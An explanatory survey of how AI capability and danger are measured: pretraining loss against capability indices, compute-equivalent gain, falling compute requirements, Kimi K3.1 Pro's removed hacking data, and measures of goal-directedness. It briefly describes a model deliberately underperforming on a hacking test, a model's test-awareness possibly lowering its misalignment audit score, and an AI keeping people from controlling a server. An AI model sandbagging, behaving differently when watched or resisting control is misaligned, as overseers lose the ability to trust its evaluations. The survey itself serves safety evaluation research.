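Replying to Pachocki, Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The table gives the losses and AECI scores that 机器之心 reports from that article, along with Epoch AI's public scores. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public index |
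|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones. If so, the gap of about 15 points in their capability scores must come mostly from later training and from the extra reasoning o1 does before it answers. The three Claude models show a similar but smaller gap. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but hardly changed loss.

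The reversal between o3 and GPT-4.5 is larger than the index's margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals, 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5 and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, don't overlap.

Loss does better when later training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both came out without the reasoning training that o1 received, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores about ten points higher on AECI. Anthropic's recent models also fall in nearly the same order on both measures:

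| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased August model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased September model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and AECI disagree on only one of the 21 pairs of models. Opus 5.5 has a higher AECI score than the unreleased August model despite its higher loss. The scores also mostly rise with the models' dates, so much of the agreement may be due to the passage of time. Date correctly predicts which model scores higher in the one pair where loss does not, because Opus 5.5 came out in September.

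AECI may favour Claude, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. AECI agrees closely with the public index on older models but not on newer ones. Fable 5, for example, scores 169.9 on AECI and 162.5 on the public index.

Both indices are also built from benchmarks, many of which consist of problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning is especially good at teaching models to solve such problems, so the index may overstate how much more capable o3 is than GPT-4.5 at work whose results are harder to check. Kaplan's comparison shows that loss doesn't capture most of the improvement in benchmark scores after pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement carries over to dangerous tasks.

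### Why the indices show no break

OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, which should have produced a jump in its scores if a lower loss makes models more capable. On 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a note on why the scores didn't jump. According to Techkoll's description of the note, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the corresponding time.

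Models may differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gets better at using tokens for reasoning can improve on benchmarks even if its loss hardly changes. Both capability indices let models use tokens flexibly, so they capture this improvement, while loss does not. METR thinks the balance between the two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

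METR suggests that OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came largely from better use of tokens, while more of it came from pretraining in 2026. Total progress could then grow steadily even though one of its components sped up. METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a type of note that receives less review than its research reports.

In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist breaks down the Epoch index by laboratory. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while its pretraining loss was flat. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

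The gains also suggest that the same drop in loss doesn't always add the same number of index points. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI score is about ten points higher. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would add about 50 points. Astra's AECI score is 176.4, only about 27 points above o3's, and that difference includes everything OpenAI improved in later training. One reason may be that written reasoning partly makes up for a weaker base model, so improving the base model adds less once a model can reason at length.

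Evaluators could test METR's hypothesis fairly easily by recalculating an index while allowing each model only a few output tokens per question. If the hypothesis is right, the break should then appear in OpenAI's scores. Some existing evidence is consistent with this, since models have improved at solving problems without written reasoning as pretraining has progressed.

### Changing the loss without changing the model's ability

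Developers can raise a model's loss in several ways without making the finished system worse. 机器之心 lists some that Kaplan discusses. Towards the end of pretraining, developers normally reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the model, and the loss usually drops as they do. If they reduced the learning rate less, the reported loss would be higher, but reinforcement learning could still make the finished model just as capable.

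A developer could also train the model on additional objectives, or replace next-token prediction with another method, such as the text diffusion that Google used for DiffusionGemma. The developer could move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. A model also predicts the test text less well if its format differs from the one the model saw in training, and a developer could leave that mismatch in place.

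Kaplan's concern is that once a number becomes a limit, developers have reasons to make choices that distort it, even if they don't intend to deceive. A high loss has almost no effect on their revenue, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look weak on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors could detect more easily. This argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities than for general ones, since most customers wouldn't notice if a model did badly on tests of hacking.

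Developers can also lower the loss without making a model more useful. If OpenAI added more of its internal code to the training data, its models would probably predict the held-out code better, even if they became no better at anything else.

Losses from different companies aren't comparable, because each company tests on its own code and some code is much more repetitive than other code. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 is less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, but Astra is the stronger model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report from a Japanese news site, notes that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

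Even the slopes can mislead, because the comparison depends on whether the fall in loss is measured in absolute or relative terms. OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year, almost four times as fast as Anthropic's 0.043 with unreleased models included, but both rates are about 17% a year as a share of each company's loss at the start of the period. Neither measure is clearly right, because some of the code, such as randomly generated identifiers, is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how much of each company's loss comes from it.

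According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers loss a much better indicator of a model's ability than its total training compute, because algorithms have improved so quickly.

### Loss and dangerous abilities

No published study seems to compare pretraining loss directly with performance in cyberattacks or AI research. The available figures allow only indirect comparisons.

The most useful comparison for cyberattacks is between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which Don't Worry About the Vase notes have similar losses, although they came out 14 months apart. GPT-5.5 completes even the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite almost every time. UK AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which implies about eightfold growth between the two releases. GPT-4.5 may have been behind the frontier in cybersecurity, which would make the difference between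 the two models larger. A warning system that relied on loss alone would probably have treated them as about equally dangerous.

For AI research, the closest comparison uses METR's capability index, which METR published with Kinniment and colleagues' evaluations of relevant skills. The index showed no break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. The lower loss may have had little effect on those skills, or the effect may come later, as developers learn to build on the stronger base models.

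Lower loss might even go with better behaviour. Kaplan compared four Claude models that were post-trained at the same time, using an automated audit in which a higher score means more misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models built on stronger base models behaved better. But Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have lowered its score. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and the audit measures how a model tends to behave, not how much harm it could do.

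Researchers could test loss more directly by giving the same simulated attack to models that loss and the index rank in opposite orders, such as o3 and GPT-4.5. They would need to run each model at several token budgets. If GPT-4.5 did better at small budgets and o3 at large ones, loss would be measuring a real ability that matters mainly when a model has few tokens to reason with.

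## Compute needed to reproduce a capability

Some researchers score a behaviour by the training compute needed to obtain it. They use compute because a FLOP is the same unit in every laboratory, whereas pretraining losses from different companies aren't comparable.

### Intrinsic performance

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) developed such a score for agents that learn to play games. Game scores rise unevenly as an agent learns, so a five-point gain can reflect a lot of learning or hardly any. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

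Hilton and colleagues replace the score with compute. They take a family of models, which differ in size but share a training method. An agent's *intrinsic performance* is the least compute with which a model of any size in the family reaches the same average score R:

I(R) = min { C : some model in the family, trained with compute C, reaches score R }

To find the least compute needed to reach a given score, researchers train models of several sizes and plot each model's score against the compute spent so far. Small models improve with little compute at first and then level off, while large ones start slowly and overtake them. The upper edge of these learning curves gives the best score for each amount of compute. Suppose a small model reaches 15 points after 4 × 10^15 FLOP, a medium one after 10^15 and a large one after 3 × 10^15. Any agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance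 of 10^15 FLOP, even if its own training took a hundred times as much.

Real learning curves are noisy, and training enough sizes to trace the edge precisely would be expensive. Hilton and colleagues instead fit one formula to all the curves together:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps the agent has played, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The first term on the right is large when the model is too small, and the second is large when training has been too short. The formula fitted well in every environment tested, once the start of training was excluded.

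In another game, CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or fails. In easy mode, the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to I^(−0.40), so halving the ratio took about 5.7 times as much compute. Going from 80% success to 89% therefore took about the same multiple of compute as going from 90% to 95%, although the first gain is almost twice as large in percentage points.

Intrinsic performance changes the spacing between scores but not their order. If a hacking test ranks two models wrongly, converting its scores into compute will keep the wrong order. A large compute figure doesn't indicate danger either. Playing the video game Dota 2 and labelling handwritten digits are both harmless, but a model of a given size needed around 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on a simple digit-labelling task.

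The better spacing of intrinsic performance doesn't help predict when a model will reach a threshold. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper from October, explain that intrinsic performance can help developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and longer training. But it can't predict how well the resulting agent will perform. By definition, the best agent that 10^19 FLOP can train has an intrinsic performance of 10^19 FLOP, whatever it is able to do.

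For predictions, they use an Elo rating instead. They run every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, count the higher score on each level as a win, and calculate ratings from these wins. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a dungeon exploration game. Predictions for runs with 10^19 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest runs used to fit the trend, were about 80 points too high in both games, equivalent to overestimating the agent's win rate by about 11 percentage points. Average game scores were much harder to extrapolate. However, an Elo rating only compares an agent with the others in its league, so it doesn't measure what the agent can do.

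Zheng and colleagues also found that a larger model scored higher than a smaller one in Craftax at 10^14 FLOP, lower at 3 × 10^14, and higher again at 10^15. They think this happened because agents first learned to fight enemies, then discovered that entering the dungeon earned more. During the switch, the agents mostly stopped fighting. So a skill can fade while both training compute and the total score rise. If dangerous skills behave the same way, there may be no single amount of compute above which a model has them.

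### Compute-equivalent gain

Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by giving them tools or better prompts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *compute-equivalent gain* to compare such enhancements. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same benefit.

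Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, and a new tool raises this to 55%. Without the tool, a model from the same family needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 55%. The tool's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the larger amount of compute to the smaller, which is 5. This gain also equals the ratio of the model's intrinsic performance with the tool to its intrinsic performance without it.

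Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from other researchers' results published up to 2023. Most enhancements had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The table gives examples, with the compute needed to add each enhancement and to run the model afterwards.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
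| Using a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompts to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

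Many of these figures are lower bounds. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters and a trained checker did better on a mathematics benchmark than one with 175 billion parameters and no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the checker was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

The gain also depends heavily on the test. Training a model to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 when people judged how well it followed them, but no gain on many other language benchmarks. One combination of techniques had an extrapolated gain of 1.2 million in mathematics. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their extrapolated figures implausibly high. Even a modest improvement can have a huge gain if additional training compute barely raises the score, because matching the improvement would then take an enormous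 amount of compute.

This is a serious problem for measuring hacking ability. A language model that can't run commands can't break into a network, however much compute went into its training. The gain from connecting it to a computer is therefore undefined, although that connection may be what makes the model dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs in such cases, but this only measures the advantage of one design over the other.

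*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements after pretraining improve efficiency about threefold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on changes to pretraining. Most individual changes produced less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. An evaluator who multiplied published gains could therefore greatly overestimate what an enhanced model can do.

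Gains can also vary with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* summarises their results, giving the gain from using a transformer as 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Simple extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000. A gain measured on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to the gain on a frontier model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses compute-equivalent gain to separate advances that bring their full benefit only at large scale from those that also work well at small scale.

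### Acquisition depth and the starting point

Both measures depend on a particular family of models. Sunehag gives a more general definition that allows any process that produces an AI system. *Acquisition depth* is the least work needed to produce, from a stated starting point, a system that meets a capability requirement:

d_{A,a}(Γ, s) = min { work A does from a on input p : |p| ≤ C(Γ) + s and the result meets Γ }

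A is the process, such as a training program, and a is its starting state. Γ is a list of requirements that in effect specifies the grasp the system must have. Each requirement consists of a task, the grade to reach, and limits on how much work and extra input the finished system may use. C(Γ) is the length of the shortest program that, when run on the reference computer, outputs a system that meets Γ, and s is a small margin.

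C(Γ) is usually tiny because, if a program can check the requirements, a short program can test every possible system in order and output the first one that passes, though this would take an extremely long time. The limit on p is therefore also small, so no one can supply the finished weights as input. Sunehag treats training data separately, as already available, so the acquisition depth can change when the data changes.

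Intrinsic performance is roughly the special case in which A is the training program for one model family, the model starts with random weights, and the only input is the model's size.

The compute needed to reproduce a capability can depend more on the starting point than on anything else. Davidson and colleagues discuss Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of benchmarks in 2023. Its developers used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train an existing LLaMA model on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Including LLaMA's pretraining, the total was about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training ChatGPT probably took around ten times that total. Training GPT-4, which wrote some of the explanations, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by common estimates.

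The compute needed to reach this level of ability therefore varies almost ten-thousandfold, depending on what we assume already exists. Someone who has the finished weights needs almost none, because copying them is quick, as the slow growth law allows. We can say how much compute a dangerous skill requires only after we specify the starting point. If a strong model's weights are public, the relevant figure for most attackers is the compute needed to add the skill to that model, which may be a tiny fraction of what training from scratch would take.

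A completed training run gives only an upper bound on acquisition depth. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, that is enough to produce the model's abilities, but 10^24 might be enough too. As with the least work for a single task, nobody can prove a useful lower bound for a realistic skill, so nobody can certify that a dangerous ability is out of reach with a given amount of compute.

### How quickly the requirement falls

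The best known upper bounds on this compute have been falling quickly. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the rate from capability scores instead. The model behind the estimate is

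C = k × log F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and b represents the quality of its algorithms and data. Models from the same family share a b, so comparing them gives k, which averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the three families gave very different answers, with central estimates of 4, 5 and 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from 1, which means no improvement, to 50.

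*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models' abilities falls. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for using the least compute. The median line shows a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average shows about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought the analysis overestimated progress but agreed that threefold was too low.

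These disagreements have large practical consequences. Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP to produce today. After two years, it would take about 10^24 FLOP if the requirement falls threefold a year, 3 × 10^23 if it falls sixfold, and 3 × 10^21 if it falls 60-fold. Only a large company could afford 10^24 FLOP, while many more groups could afford 3 × 10^21.

The estimates differ partly because MIRI's includes improvements after pretraining, such as distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The *Rosetta Stone* estimate leaves out distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the teacher's. For dangerous capabilities, MIRI's approach seems more relevant, since an attacker doesn't care whether a model trained with little compute learned from one trained with much more.

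Estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the halving time between six and eight months. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the computation needed to run a model on a given problem, rather than to train it. There is no obvious reason why the computation needed for each should fall at the same rate.

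Epoch AI's review found published estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by anywhere from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Good data is scarce because companies often don't disclose training compute and benchmarks saturate quickly. Some methods also wrongly assume that every laboratory has equally good algorithms and data at any given time, and correcting for this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. In a simpler comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU knowledge benchmark, which implies a fall of only two- to fivefold a year.

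Part of the measured algorithmic progress may come from larger compute budgets instead of new ideas. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 10. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they could account for a factor of 3,360, most of it from the switch to transformers. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact factor is uncertain. Even if nobody had improved transformers after inventing them, their advantage over LSTMs would have grown each year as budgets grew. This would look like steady progress if LSTMs were the baseline, although a comparison with the first transformers would show none.

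If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress has helped groups with small budgets much less than the headline rates suggest, at least when they train from scratch. Distillation and public weights, however, reduce the compute these groups need. The largest budgets also keep growing, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

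All these rates describe general benchmarks or pretraining loss. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster, for example if someone published a good set of training examples for it.

### What a count of training compute misses

Total training compute was a fairly reliable guide to capability when pretraining accounted for 90–99% of that compute. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI gives three reasons why the link has weakened. These reasons also affect legal limits based on compute.

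A FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute to train than GPT-4o, yet it scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. Some of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same additional compute on pretraining would have changed the score very little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

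Giving reinforcement learning a fixed extra weight can't correct for this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that there is little data on how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute, and that this kind of training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. A weight calculated from o1 would already be out of date.

Developers also use compute that the usual totals leave out. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A full count would include training the teacher and running it to produce examples for the student. Developers may also use other models to write training data or grade answers during reinforcement learning. Writing synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 used about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining budget. Even a complete total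 would be hard to interpret, because the same teacher can train many students, and it's unclear how much of the teacher's compute to assign to each.

Finally, tools and surrounding software can make a model more capable without further training. Compute-equivalent gain can express some of these improvements in FLOP, but these FLOP are hypothetical, so they don't appear in a developer's records.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed skills

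Changing the training data can also change a dangerous skill with almost no change in compute. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%.

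The removed material was probably a small part of the training data, and Moonshot could have replaced it with the same amount of other text. Both versions would then have used the same training compute, although one failed the test twice as often (19% of the time instead of 9.5%). In this case, the benchmark detects a difference in dangerous capability that can't be detected by measuring training compute.

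The scores also suggest that most of the model's hacking ability didn't depend on the removed material. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. In log-odds, which stretch out differences near 100%, the reduction was about 27%. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming and reasoning skill, which Moonshot wouldn't want to remove.

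To express the effect of the removal in FLOP, researchers would have to train a family of models without the material and measure how much more compute they need to reach 90.5%. The predecessor can't replace such a family because it probably differs from the new model in many other ways.

Researchers could also measure how much further training it takes to restore the skill, which is an acquisition depth that starts from the finished model. Suppose two models both score 10% on a hacking test and are then given the same kind of training. One reaches 80% after 10^18 FLOP, while the other needs 10^22. The first model probably had most of the skill already but didn't show it on the test, perhaps because its developer had trained it to refuse or because it was deliberately doing badly. The second had to learn much more. Unlike intrinsic performance, this measure can separate models that a benchmark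 ranks as equal.

If a little training restores a skill that a model seemed to lack, this shows that the skill takes little compute to reproduce. The same training should also be run on a similar model that never had the skill. If that model learns just as quickly, the training examples may be teaching the skill rather than restoring it. A slow recovery is only weak evidence that the skill is absent, because the compute needed depends on the examples and the method, and someone with better ones might restore the skill with less.

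This matters more for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for a closed model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that the weights became public on November 4, so Moonshot can no longer control what further training people give the model. The test scores don't show how much training it would take to raise the score from 81% back to 90.5%. It may not take much, since the model already has most of the skill and information about software flaws is widely available.

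## Complexity measures as signs of agency

The compute needed to restore a skill shows how easily someone could obtain it, but not what the system would do with it. *Agency* is choosing actions that bring about goals across changing circumstances. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on a similar definition by Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that would act differently if it knew its actions had different effects.

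A model can be very capable without being much of an agent. If it writes exploits only on request, the danger comes mainly from its users, and restricting access removes much of it. A model that pursues a goal for days and finds another method whenever one is blocked could cause harm that no user intended. Two models with the same hacking score could therefore need different safeguards, so a threshold might consider agency as well as capability.

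### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter combined goals and complexity in a single measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give a system π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a program can simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program, and V(π, μ) is the average total reward π collects in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

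Nobody can calculate this sum exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses, as a justification for the weights. The weights would be a problem for measuring danger, because a company's computer network takes a very long program to simulate, so it would hardly affect the score.

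As Sunehag points out, the measure also does not account for how much computation the system itself uses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) analyses a version in which later rewards count for less. A long enough finite table of the ideal agent's first moves can therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum, although the table does no planning.

Leike and Hutter's main objection is that scores depend on the choice of reference machine. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but here complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold. Suppose a machine gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where doing nothing at the first step earns the maximum reward forever and any other first action earns nothing. Every system that starts by doing nothing then scores above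 0.999, and every other system scores below 0.001. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable behaviour, including never doing anything, some reference machine gives it close to the top score.

Even with a natural choice of machine, universal intelligence would mostly measure capability. The environments supply the rewards, so a system can score highly by pursuing the goals it is given, without having any of its own.

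### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, address agency more directly by asking which of two descriptions better predicts a system's behaviour. A device description gives rules for reacting to what the system observes. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

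P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed actions, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

In a simplified case that we can work through by hand, a robot starts in a maze facing right. It moves three cells right, three up, three right and three up, and reaches a red balloon by the only shortest route. No wall ever forces the robot to turn. The maze also contains three other balloons.

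The agent descriptions give each balloon a 1/4 chance of being the goal. They include no assumption that the robot is reliable, so its first best move has a probability of 1/2, the next 2/3, the next 3/4 and so on. Twelve best moves in a row have a probability of 1/13, so the whole path has a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/13, or 1/52.

The device descriptions can use only the robot's last move and whether there is a wall ahead. They give each possible move a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4), where N is how often the same situation has come up before and n is how often the robot then made that move. When facing right, the robot went right five times and up twice. When facing up, it went up four times and right once. Multiplying the twelve probabilities gives about 1 in 700,000, so the odds favour the agent description by more than 13,000 to 1.

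Orseau and colleagues ran similar comparisons in a simulated grid. A path straight to a balloon favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. A path that took 66 steps instead of the minimum 36 favoured it even more strongly, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. Running in circles for 25 steps favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. A path that followed the walls also favoured the device description, although an observer might say that the system wanted to avoid the walls.

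These results depend on which descriptions the observer allows. When the system headed for one balloon and then switched to another, it looked like an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed goals to change. Similarly, a device description that could count to three would predict our robot's path very well. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

### Optimisation power and goal-directedness

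Another approach is to measure how hard the outcome would be to reach by chance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes

optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

There are 4^12, or about 17 million, ways to make twelve moves in the maze, and only one reaches the red balloon. If every sequence is equally likely by default, the robot's optimisation power is 24 bits.

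This calculation requires knowing the goal. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we decide afterwards that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore suggests attributing a goal only when doing so shortens the overall description of what happens and no better description leaves goals out. For example, we don't need to attribute a goal to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" already predicts every flip.

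Commenters objected that the formula ignores the number of attempts. A program that tries millions of random paths and keeps the best one gets the same 24 bits as a robot that plans its route once. The score also depends on the default distribution, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes as the outcomes we would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts a system's choices compared with random guessing. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is, for step-by-step decisions,

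MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(action) − log(1/number of options)]

The sum covers the system's decisions. π_β models a system that pursues the goal with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. When β is zero, the model acts at random, and as β rises it chooses the best actions more often.

In their example, a mouse goes left or right to look for cheese. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 80%, and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese or always avoids it scores 1 bit. Our robot scores 24 bits if it always makes the single best move.

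Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of agency. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The best behaviour's score fell because more behaviours would have reached the target anyway.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the evaluator allows producing exactly those actions to count as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If the evaluator leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

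Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so moving at random looks the same as seeking the black hole. They also ask whether a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. These are good reasons to distrust a single number for agency in general. But a safety evaluator can choose a specific worrying goal, such as keeping people from controlling a server, and test how well that goal predicts what the system does. Such a test is still useful, although it would miss goals that nobody thought of.

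### Tests on language models

A system that wants something but lacks the skill to get it can look aimless. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by defining goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

Achievable performance is what a model could do if it fully used the skills it shows on smaller tasks. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's skills would allow 17 cm. If it builds a 16.5 cm tower, it gains 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

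Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In the first task, the models built the tallest two-block tower using noisy height measurements, which they could repeat. In the second, they were given the heights and had to plan how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, they built those towers while 20% of actions went wrong at random and snippets of Wikipedia appeared as distractions. The fourth task combined the other three. The researchers estimated achievable performance by testing each skill separately and using the errors to simulate 10,000 attempts.

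Most models did worse than their skills allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after one measurement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still did much worse than it could have.

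Goal-directedness also differed from capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them. However, all the tasks used blocks, and the tests covered only goals given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often invented responses from the environment.

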